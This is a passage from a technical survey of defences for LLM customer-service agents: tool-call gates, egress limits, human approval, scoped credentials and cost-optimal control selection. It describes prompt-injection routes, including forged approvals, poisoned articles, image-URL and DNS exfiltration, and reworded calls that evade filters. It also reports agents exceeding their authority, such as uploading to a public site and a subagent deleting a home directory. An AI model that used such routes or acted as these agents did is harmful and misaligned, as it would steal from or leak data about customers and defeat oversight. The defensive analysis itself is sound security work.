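The argument checks provide most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test on ASB with another model, Llama3.3-70B, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the second model's ability to add permissions barely changed that rate, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. ToolFence is fairly fast because software allows or blocks most calls without running a model. On 200 AgentDojo cases, it took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL.

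The AgentLAB result is much worse than the others. Those attacks plant several false records that together make a malicious action look like a necessary step, and the second model may then grant too broad a permission. So the gate is weak where it relies on a model's judgement. Li and colleagues also used attacks that other people had written or optimised beforehand, so an attacker who designed false records to persuade ToolFence's second model might do better.

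ToolFence also relies on the initial request being trustworthy. In one banking task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, and ToolFence accepted it. The shop has this problem with every ticket, so, as with CaMeL, it would have to start from its own procedures rather than the ticket.

### LeanGuard and rules with proofs

Someone still has to write those procedures as exact rules, and the software that applies them may have bugs. LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues' gate, addresses the bugs. Its rules are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the gate decides as follows:

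allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) AND (every requirement holds) AND (no prohibition applies) AND (no check produces an error)

The check treats missing information as an error and refuses the action. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, a shop could require that the agent has read an order before changing it, or that nobody has already refunded it. If an action needs the customer's confirmation, that confirmation is valid only once and only for the exact action the customer was shown.

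Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the gate allows satisfies the policy as written. The proof doesn't show that the policy is the right one. It also assumes that the gate has accurate information about orders and customers and that every consequential call passes through it. Whoever installs the gate has to ensure this complete mediation.

LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. The tasks include no attackers, so the agents' forbidden calls were their own mistakes. At least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something without the gate, and none did with it, which follows from the design. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in two sets of runs, mostly for the reasons below. Some calls failed for more than one reason.

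| Reason for stopping the call | Example | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Invalid call | Using a tool that only the customer has | 551 |
| Wrong order of events | Acting before identifying the customer | 411 |
| Policy forbids it | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has already left | 157 |

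The gate's refusals reduced the share of tasks completed from 72.7% to 68.9% when they included no explanation, and to 70.9% when they included the rule the call had broken. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be chance. In the retail tasks, which are the closest to the shop's work, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with an explanation.

On DTap, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. These results are harder to interpret because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read, which prevents legitimate bookings as well as false ones. As a result, the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecoms tests are more informative because their legitimate tasks rarely required changes. In those tests, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%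 with no loss of completed tasks.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a check can detect the problem only from the file's history.

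Their gate therefore records what each file came from. If the agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the recorded sources of every input:

sources(z′) ⊇ sources(z₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(zₖ)

The gate checks the sources of report.csv before the file is sent, and blocks it because they include raw invoices. It would also block the file if the gate's records were incomplete. In tests with two small models, the gate reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one model, and from 58 to 7 in 120 attacks on the other. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Under a fixed set of attacks designed to evade the gate, harmful actions by the first model rose from 6 to 12.

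AGATE, Zhang and colleagues' gate, keeps a ledger of approvals and a register of text the agent has read, and carries both from step to step. An approval must come from the operator's settings or a real click in the software, so a document claiming that somebody has approved an action adds nothing to the ledger. By default, a click covers one exact set of arguments for up to three uses within 30 minutes. The register stores text as overlapping 12-character pieces. When the agent sends something across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for those pieces in the outgoing call.

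The paper reports 153 attack-chain records, of which 76 come from incidents and earlier studies, 49 compare ways of delivering an attack, and 28 fill gaps in coverage. Zhang and colleagues ran most of them without AGATE to find out what agents would do, so the total isn't a count of blocked attacks. In the delivery tests, agents carried out 12 of 46 visibly harmful attacks and 23 of 52 that looked like routine work, although the scenarios differed in other ways too.

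The evidence on blocking comes mainly from 12 scenarios with business tools. AGATE refused 28 calls when the operator had allowed all 22 tools, 21 calls with a minimal list of allowed tools for each scenario, and 19 calls with an empty list. An agent may trigger several refusals in one attack, so these counts don't give a success rate.

In one scenario, which closely resembles the shop's P3, a memory file contains a forged statement that the user has approved refunds indefinitely. AGATE refused the refund for lack of authority when the list of tools was empty. If the refund tool were on the list, the agent could call it even without the forged approval.

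In another scenario, AGATE refused a request to delete emails permanently because it contained text from an untrusted source, but when the agent reworded the request, the call went through. AGATE also refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read. Hossain and colleagues' approach doesn't depend on wording, since a rewritten file stays linked to its sources, but it treats a file as sensitive even if nothing sensitive was copied into it. The shop should prefer that kind of error for customer records, where a leak would do serious harm and the right recipient is usually obvious.

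### Limits on where data can go

An outgoing-traffic limit, often called an egress control, restricts which network addresses the agent's computer can contact. A firewall can enforce it from outside the agent. It also applies to programs that the agent starts from a shell, so it covers some actions that a tool-call gate misses.

Such limits are useful even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt, and that check now takes into account whether a repository is public or private, because a command that is routine for a private repository can leak code if the repository is public.

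But data can still leak through a service on the list of approved destinations. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch any address. Zhang and colleagues tested a subtler route, using instructions that told the agent to copy a value from a file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. Anyone who controlled that domain could then read the value. Without AGATE, agents on both platforms made the request. Strictly isolating the agent's tools avoids many of these gaps, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

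A network limit can't control who receives the agent's email, because the shop has to let the agent reach the mail server, and the mail server will deliver to anyone. The gate must therefore check every recipient. AGATE's limit on targets accepts a call if any one of the targets it finds is permitted, so an attacker could add an unapproved recipient to a message addressed to an approved one.

### How carefully people review

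When no rule can determine whether a call is acceptable, designers usually ask a person to decide. The evidence on how well human review works is discouraging.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, a gate in which a model judges each call, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

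Anthropic was promoting auto mode. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a tired reviewer to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

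Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. People may also lack the information they need to judge an action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

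Letting people write standing rules doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. As a result, they blocked less than the people with no rules.

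Better prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review agents' requests, half of which were harmful. With a plain description of the next action, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. A full log of earlier steps and the user's original restriction reduced this to 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced it to 24.2%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. That rate is still high, and the shop's staff would probably be less alert than these volunteers because they would see harmful requests far less often.

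The shop should therefore reserve human approval for decisions its rules can't make, and show the approver the evidence along with the request.

### What rules c and e need to contain

Control c has to prevent the leak on P1 and P2. A rule that searched outgoing emails for customer data would fail if the agent reworded the data, so c should depend on which records the agent has opened. Let D be the set of customers whose records it has opened during the current ticket, and let A(i) be the addresses the shop had approved for customer i before the ticket arrived. Then

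allow an email ⇔ for every recipient r and every customer i in D, r is in A(i).

On P1, the attacker's ticket leads the agent to open another customer's record. The attacker's address isn't approved for that customer, so the gate blocks the email, whatever it contains. If the agent has opened two customers' records, it usually can't email either of them, so a staff member has to take over. The harness also has to start each ticket with a clean context, or the model could still have access to records that are missing from D.

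For P2, rule c must also remove images and links except those to a fixed list of the shop's own pages. Otherwise, a poisoned article could make the agent hide a customer's details in an image URL, as in EchoLeak. The reply would pass the recipient check because it goes to the right customer, but it would still leak the details.

Control e covers P3, P4 and P5. For a refund of a sum x on order o to account k, it should be

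allow the refund ⇔ x + refunded(o) ≤ owed(o) AND k = payer(o).

Here payer(o) is the account that paid for the order, and refunded(o) includes refunds still in progress, so two requests in quick succession can't both pass. The gate must calculate owed(o) itself from the order, the record of returned goods and the shop's refund terms. The shop needs to keep those terms in a separate table that only its staff can edit, because if they came from the knowledge base, a poisoned article could still change them and P5 would stay open.

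| Path | What the attacker tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Has another customer's record emailed out | The address isn't approved for that customer |
| P2 | Does the same through an article, or hides data in an image | The address isn't approved, and the gate removes the image |
| P3, P4 | Claims that a manager approved a refund | The gate ignores the claim and finds nothing owed |
| P5 | Changes the refund terms or the account in an article | The terms and the account come from the shop's own records |

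Both rules also need complete mediation, which means the mail server and the payment service should reject any request that hasn't come through the gate. The shop can arrange this by keeping the agents' credentials in the gate. If refunds carry a free-text reference, the gate should use fixed wording for it. Otherwise an attacker who is owed a refund could get an agent to write another customer's details there.

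Rule e will block some refunds the shop wants to make, such as a goodwill payment for a late parcel. A manager can approve these in the staff system, and each approval should cover one order, one sum and one account. The manager needs to see the order, what the shop owes on it, and who wrote each claim in the case summary. A manager who saw only the payments agent's summary could approve the false refund on P3 in good faith, and the gate would let it through.

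## Limits on delegated authority

A gate checks each call and will get some wrong. Even then, an attacker who steers an agent can do only what the agent's credentials permit. P1 and P2 both need the support agent's right to open customer records, and P3, P4 and P5 all need the payments agent's finance credential. Reducing either one limits what an attacker can do through every path that uses it, whatever text steered the agent.

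For refunds, the limit is simple arithmetic:

largest possible loss = number of refunds the credential allows × largest sum per refund

If the finance credential allows any number of refunds of up to $500 each, an attacker who steers the payments agent can keep taking money until somebody notices. A credential that allows only one $30 refund limits the loss to $30.

### Having a tool and having permission

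People use "permission" for three different things, which the shop's refund function illustrates.

| Question | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Does the agent have the tool? | The payments agent can call the refund function |
| Do the rules allow a call with these values? | The account belongs to a customer and the sum is under the limit |
| Do they allow it for this person and purpose? | The shop owes this customer this sum on this order |

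The false refund on P3 fails only the last test, and common software doesn't even apply the second. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values in a call. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a request to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's.

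Developers can still add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may apply some that its public code doesn't show, but the shop can't assume that its toolkit performs these checks. The gap is more serious with low-cost models. In a related test, injections presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

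Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares the values in each call with lists and spending limits that the operator sets. It blocked all 48 prepared evasions and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal. An earlier version accepted "not a number" as an amount of money, because that value is never greater than the limit. ScopeGate suits a merchant with one payout account, but the shop's list of approved accounts would have to include every customer, and the attacker may be one of them.

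### How P3 passes every check

Suppose the attacker's ticket says that a manager has approved a $400 refund. Each step has a reasonable check, and P3 passes them all.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files the ticket | May customers file tickets? | Yes |
| The support agent summarises it | May this agent read tickets? | Yes |
| The support agent hands over the case | Does the message really come from the support agent? | Yes |
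| The payments agent requests the refund | Does this agent have the refund function? | Yes |
| The payment service pays | Is the credential valid? | Yes |

No manager approved anything, but none of the checks covers approval. Better authentication wouldn't help, because everyone in the chain is who they claim to be. More generally, Yang and colleagues describe how a summary or handoff can drop the origin or purpose that a later decision needs, even when every exchange is valid. Surapani and colleagues add that the final tool often receives a credential that identifies the agent's software rather than the user.

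Limits on an agent's authority can be lost in handoffs even without an attacker. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For example, an agent had to draft a referral letter but also had a tool that could fax it. Agents working alone took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. When supervisors passed the work down to other agents, the rate averaged 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one layer of supervision to 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

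A careful supervising model doesn't solve this. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of the supervised tasks. When Sol supervised cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%. The supervising Sol dropped the limits in both cases, but Sol workers usually held back anyway. Xu and colleagues also report that in July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

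### Credentials for one task

The direct remedy is to replace standing credentials with ones that cover a single task and expire quickly. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed credential, called a token, for each approved call. In its banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must already have permission to read the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source. A separate gateway verifies the token before the payment runs.

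Expiry and call limits alone can't distinguish a genuine payment from a false one made within the same 30 seconds, so the rule on recipients has to do that. The agent also has to declare a purpose for each call, but the model supplies it, so it isn't evidence of good intent.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of injection attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed, without and with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
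|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 5.9 points |

Each condition ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to give a harmful reply, which no credential can prevent. Others used a value that the policy didn't restrict or a source that it failed to mark as untrusted.

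The harness in *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses broader tokens. At the start of a session, it issues one for each tool, valid for 600 seconds and up to 50 calls. In the shop, such a refund token would still allow 50 false refunds in ten minutes. But the harness can also withdraw tools in stages. It sorts them into five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. Each time it detects an attack, it disables the most dangerous tier still available, and it restores one tier after five consecutive safe actions.

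SafeHarness combines these tokens with input filters, checks by a second model, and a way to restore earlier states. Lin and colleagues compared it with an unprotected agent and with one whose safety policy was only in its instructions. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning, on 200 tasks with simulated tools.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeed: unprotected, policy in instructions, SafeHarness | Tasks with a meaningful response: unprotected, SafeHarness |
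|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.2%, 38.7%, 26.4% | 95.3%, 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4%, 29.2%, 20.2% | 86.5%, 77.9% |
| Agent that stores new skills | 60.9%, 53.0%, 38.0% | 95.3%, 95.1% |

The figures don't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the other protections. Lin and colleagues say the response rate is lower with a critic because unsafe actions are blocked. That may be partly right, since the benchmark includes many tasks an agent should refuse, but the rate fell by 12 points even in runs without attacks.

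The middle figures for attacks show how well a permission list works when only the model interprets it. The list helps on average, but an attacker can persuade the model that an action is authorised. In one attack, Lin and colleagues inserted a fake conversation in which the user had authorised everything in advance. Against the agent that stored skills, this succeeded 70% of the time with no policy and 75% with the policy in the agent's instructions. The difference may be due to chance, but the written policy clearly didn't protect the agent from a forged approval, which P3 also uses.

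### Acting for a user and recording the chain

A service account is an account that belongs to software. If the support agent uses one that can open every record, the database cannot determine whose ticket the agent is handling. Using the customer's own rights instead closes P1, as the filter on customer records did.

The usual way to lend such rights is OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time and that one app calls one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent reuse the user's token, which hides the agent's involvement, or give the agent a broad permanent key.

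Several designs record the chain of delegation:

- OAuth Token Exchange swaps one token for another that records who is acting for whom, according to *Delegation Without Trust*.
- *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. The user signs the delegation token, which states when it expires or how to revoke it.
- Agentic JWT, as *HDP* (2026) describes it, ties an agent's actions to an authenticated statement of what the user intended.
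- *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires the chain to start with a human user. Each token contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can quietly replace a link.

These chains have no standard format yet, and *AI Identity* reports that both NIST and industry guidance treat this as an obstacle for companies.

On P3, the record would show that a customer started the chain and that no manager signed anything. That helps only if the payment service requires a manager's signature for refunds beyond what the shop owes. The signatures prove only who passed on the case summary, so a false summary can still have valid signatures.

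### Attenuation

A record of the chain doesn't limit what each agent may do. Attenuation does, by ensuring that a handoff can preserve or reduce authority but never increase it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calculates each agent's authority S from that of the previous one:

S(agent) = S(previous agent) ∩ S(agent's role)

Suppose a user lets an agent read an inbox, and that agent passes the task to a finance agent whose role covers reading invoices in the inbox and making payments. The user's permission and the finance agent's role overlap only on reading invoices, so the finance agent can't pay anyone during this task. This limit would have stopped the invoice attack that Surapani and colleagues traced. Macaroons and Biscuit, two existing kinds of token, work on the same principle, in that anyone who holds a token can add restrictions to it but nobody can remove them.

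AgentCap's rule for handoffs is stricter. Each new token must cover the same action and resource as the previous one, allow no more calls, and expire no later. It must also allow fewer further handoffs, so the chain has to end.

Attenuation would block every refund if applied directly to the shop. The chain starts with a customer, who has no right to issue refunds, so the payments agent would inherit no such right. The authority has to come from the shop. Its order system could issue a token for one refund on one order, and the support agent could pass that token to the payments agent. Some component still needs broad authority to issue tokens for any order, but it can be ordinary software that never reads a ticket.

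Delegation also requires deciding how far to narrow authority at each handoff, which models do badly. Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first checked every call against a policy that another model had derived from the user's original request and that the harness kept outside the chain. It reduced reserved actions in every team of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed the policy along the chain and let each agent narrow it. This eliminated reserved actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. The delegating agents removed too much authority because they couldn't foresee what later agents would need.

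Both results assume that the user approves every confirmation request. They are evidence against letting models choose the restrictions, but are less of a problem for *Bounded Agents* and AgentCap, where software applies the restrictions.

Attenuation also doesn't track how many agents use a permission. As *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out, two agents can each hold the same narrow permission when only one of them should use it. If the support agent passed copies of a refund token to two payments agents, neither copy would grant more than the original, but the shop could pay the refund twice. To prevent this, the shop needs a central record of refunds, such as the one in control e.

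### Permissions that are harmful together

Some permissions are safe separately but dangerous together. AgentCap lets an operator forbid such pairs. In an example customer-service policy with eight permissions, its checker examined all 28 pairs and identified six forbidden ones. It also found that the rules made it impossible to delete a customer, because deletion both required and excluded the same permission. The shop can't use this method to separate reading records from sending email, because its support agent needs both to answer a customer.

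*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches the restriction to the data, as APPA's labels do. It is designed to prevent "permission laundering", in which a series of permitted calls has a forbidden result. For example, an agent might summarise a salary spreadsheet and email the summary outside the company.

ChainCaps gives every piece of data a budget B, the set of actions and destinations for which the agent may use it. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the budget becomes

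B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's output may ever be allowed. If the salaries may appear only on the user's screen, so may the summary, and ChainCaps blocks the email. It can't tell which parts of the model's input influenced a given output, so it assumes that all of them did.

Jiang and colleagues ran 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks on five models, three times each. Between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and between 0% and 4.8% with it. The models completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks with ChainCaps, compared with 100% without it. The checks added about 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts or shell commands whose effects ChainCaps couldn't observe, or indirect injection.

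The main drawback is that someone must describe each tool's sources, destinations and limits. In a separate test, when experts wrote the descriptions, ChainCaps blocked every attack and every harmless task succeeded. With naive descriptions, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and the agents completed only half of the harmless tasks. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of harmless tasks, or 20% when it cleared the accumulated restrictions between tasks.

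In the shop, Ana's record would have a budget allowing email only to Ana, which would cover P1 and P2 much as control c does. For P3, the shop could give ticket text a budget that excludes refunds and carry that budget through the handoff. This would block the false refund, but also every genuine refund that began with a ticket. ChainCaps allows exceptions through single-use signed tokens, but the shop would still need a reliable way to decide when to issue one.

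### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

An agent can also start without its dangerous tools. In Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose, software plans a route from the current state of the task to its goal. At each step, the agent can call only

visible tools = {t in next steps : t is low-risk OR t's authorisation is in the state}.

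An agent that only has to summarise an email never gets the tool that sends one. If the task is to reply, the sending tool becomes available after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The harness must also refuse calls to hidden tools, since a model might guess their names.

The planner penalizes risky tools, so it chooses a longer safe route over a short dangerous one. Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 tools, using a simulated agent that followed every injection it could.

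| What the agent can call | Injected high-risk calls that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 100% | 100% |
| Only tools on the route, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, penalty too low | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, recommended penalty | 0% | 100% |

With the low penalty, the planner chose dangerous shortcuts that the authorisation check blocked, so half the tasks that needed a high-risk tool failed. Seven real models also made no injected high-risk calls under the recommended setting. They processed about 17% more text than when the filter ignored risk, mostly because of the extra authorisation steps.

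These results follow largely from the design, since an agent can't call a missing tool, and the 25% comes from the share of test tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks themselves and haven't yet used an independent benchmark. They did test the most important assumption, that an attacker can't forge the authorisation. When injected text could set the authorisation, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the check.

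P3 is that kind of forgery. If the payments agent's software accepted the case summary as proof of a manager's approval, the refund function would appear when the attacker wanted it. On P5, the customer is entitled to a refund, so the refund function has to be visible. Causal gating doesn't check the values in a call, so it wouldn't detect the changed amount and account.

### Taking authority back

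An operator who discovers an attack also needs to cancel permissions that agents have already passed on. A service can verify a token's signature by itself, but it needs current information to know whether someone has revoked the token. AgentCap therefore checks every link in the delegation chain each time it verifies a token, which takes about 0.15 milliseconds for three levels of delegation. Without this check, a revoked token keeps working until it expires, which takes up to 30 seconds for AgentCap's payment token and ten minutes for SafeHarness's tokens.

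Suppose the shop's staff spot the malicious ticket after the support agent has handed over the case. Disabling the support agent won't stop the refund if the payments agent uses its own finance credential. If the payments agent's authority comes from the support agent's token, revoking that token stops the refund, but it doesn't delete false notes from memory or recall a sent email. Yang and colleagues note that when agents can create other agents, designers must also decide what trust the new agents inherit.

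Attackers can exploit automatic revocation to block an agent's legitimate work. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal action raises it by 1% of the difference between the score and 1. Three refusals in a row reduce the score to about 0.27, and AgentCap then isolates the agent. But the example banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so even one refusal would block payments until the agent had completed about 79 normal actions. An attacker who couldn't steal from the shop might still stop its refunds by sending tickets that provoke refusals.

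### What control d catches

Control d checks the claims in a handoff before the payments agent reads them. The rule it needs is

accept the handoff ⇔ every claim that the refund relies on comes from a source entitled to make it.

A manager's approval must come from the staff system, and order details must come from the order database. Ordinary software, not the support agent's model, should look up these facts and attach them to the case, because the model may already be repeating the attacker's text. The supposed approval comes from a ticket on P3 and from an article on P4, so d rejects both. It can't detect a customer's lie about something the shop lets customers report, such as whether a parcel arrived.

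P1 and P2 involve no handoff, so d doesn't affect them. It misses P5 because P5's handoff contains nothing false, and the payments agent opens the poisoned article only after d has finished.

The shop could extend control d by attaching a token that fixes the order, the account and a maximum sum. That would stop the article from redirecting the money, but not from inflating the refund within that maximum. The shop would therefore still need control e to block P5 at the point of payment.

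## Choosing controls under a limited budget

Any of the shop's three minimal cut sets, {a, b}, {c, e} and {b, c, d}, would close all five paths if its controls worked. But every control costs money to build, slows the agents down or gets in the way of honest customers, and some do all three. Suppose the shop has combined these drawbacks into a single score for each control.

| Control | Paths it closes | Cost | Main expense |
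|---|---|---|---|
| a: filters tickets | P1, P3 | 2 | Honest tickets that staff have to check |
| b: staff approve article edits | P2, P4, P5 | 3 | Staff time, and articles that appear late |
| c: limits who can receive a customer's data | P1, P2 | 1 | A short rule in the gate |
| d: checks claims in the handoff | P3, P4 | 1 | A few database lookups |
| e: checks each refund against the order | P3, P4, P5 | 3 | A table of refund terms, and refunds that get stuck |

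The totals are 5 for {a, b}, 4 for {c, e} and 5 for {b, c, d}. If the other costs stay the same, {c, e} remains the cheapest as long as e costs less than 4.

### The choice as an optimisation problem

For any system, let k(j) be the cost of control j, and let x(j) be 1 if the defender installs it and 0 otherwise. The defender wants to

minimise Σ k(j) × x(j),
so that every path has at least one control j with x(j) = 1 that closes it.

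This is the hitting-set problem with a price on each control.

A single price forces the defender to decide how many dollars an hour's delay is worth, which people may reasonably dispute. The alternative is to set separate limits. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, use one budget for the direct cost of controls and another for the work of operating them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, also limit the chance that any sensor in the network raises a false alarm. If control j does so with probability f(j), and the controls are independent, that chance is

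1 − Π (1 − f(j)).

Three controls that each interrupt 2% of honest tasks would together interrupt almost 6%, although each looks harmless alone.

### When the problem is easy and when it is hard

The shop's problem is easy because each control blocks only one connection. Control a sits between the tickets and the support agent, b between the suppliers and the knowledge base, c between the support agent and outgoing email, d between the two agents, and e between the payments agent and the refund. The shop therefore faces a minimum cut problem, which means finding the cheapest set of connections to remove so that no route leads from a start to an end. Standard algorithms solve this quickly, even on large graphs. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) points out that separating ordinary accounts from privileged ones in a company's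 Windows network resembles this problem.

The theory of minimum cuts also gives a short proof that the shop can't spend less than 4. Assign a weight of 1 to P1, 1 to P3 and 2 to P5. Every control costs at least the total weight of the paths it closes. For example, e costs 3 and closes P3 and P5, whose weights add up to 3. A set of controls that closes every path must therefore cost at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is what {c, e} costs.

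The problem becomes hard when one control acts on several connections at once. Suppose the shop could buy one filter that covered tickets, articles and handoffs for a single price. Researchers model this by giving each connection a label, such as the type of attack it needs, and letting the defender remove all connections with the same label together. *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming* (2019) traces this version to attack graphs, where disabling each type of attack has a cost. The paper reports two guarantees for approximate methods. One limits the answer to the optimum times the length of the longest path, and the other to the optimum times the largest number of connections that share a label. If every label has only one connection, the second factor is 1 and the problem is an ordinary minimum cut again.

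Attack steps with several preconditions cause the same difficulty. In 2002, Jha, Sheyner and Wing proved in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that finding the smallest set of security measures that stops an attacker from reaching the goal is equivalent to the minimum hitting-set problem. No known method solves either problem efficiently in every case. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing therefore convert the problem to a standard form and accept an approximate answer.

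Other work on network hardening looked for exact answers. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues computed which starting conditions a defender should change to guarantee the safety of chosen resources. In *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012) argue against exact methods because they don't scale to large networks. They also object that costs aren't independent, since patching many machines may cost little more than patching one. The shop could likewise pay less than 4 for c and e by putting them in one gateway.

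Choosing the best controls within a budget is hard in general but may still be manageable in practice. Five controls allow only 32 combinations, which a person could check in an afternoon. For much larger systems, Malacaria and Zhang use an existing solver that can typically find the best set of controls on an attack graph of 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

### Choosing one control at a time

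Many defenders would skip the solver and use a greedy method, repeatedly buying whichever control closes the most open paths per unit of cost. In the shop, c and d each close two paths for 1 unit, while a, b and e close only one path per unit. The shop buys c, which closes P1 and P2, and then d, which closes P3 and P4. Only P5 remains, and either b or e will close it for 3 units. The total is 5 units, one more than necessary.

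The usual repair is pruning, in which the defender removes any control that later choices have made redundant. If the shop chose e for P5, d is redundant because e also closes P3 and P4. Removing d leaves {c, e} at a cost of 4. If the shop chose b instead, pruning doesn't help, because {b, c, d} is already minimal.

Swapping controls before pruning solves this. Replacing b with e costs nothing extra, still closes every path, and makes d unnecessary. Lin and colleagues use a similar idea to place sensors. Their method starts with a sensor on every connection that supports one, then downgrades or removes sensors until the set fits the budget, preferring changes that save a lot and lose little. Finally, it tries upgrades and swaps. On cases small enough to solve exactly, its results were on average 3.64% short of the best possible.

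If no control closes more than three paths, greedy selection costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 times the optimum. That guarantee is useful for a large system, but a small shop can check all 32 combinations and avoid the risk of paying up to 83% too much.

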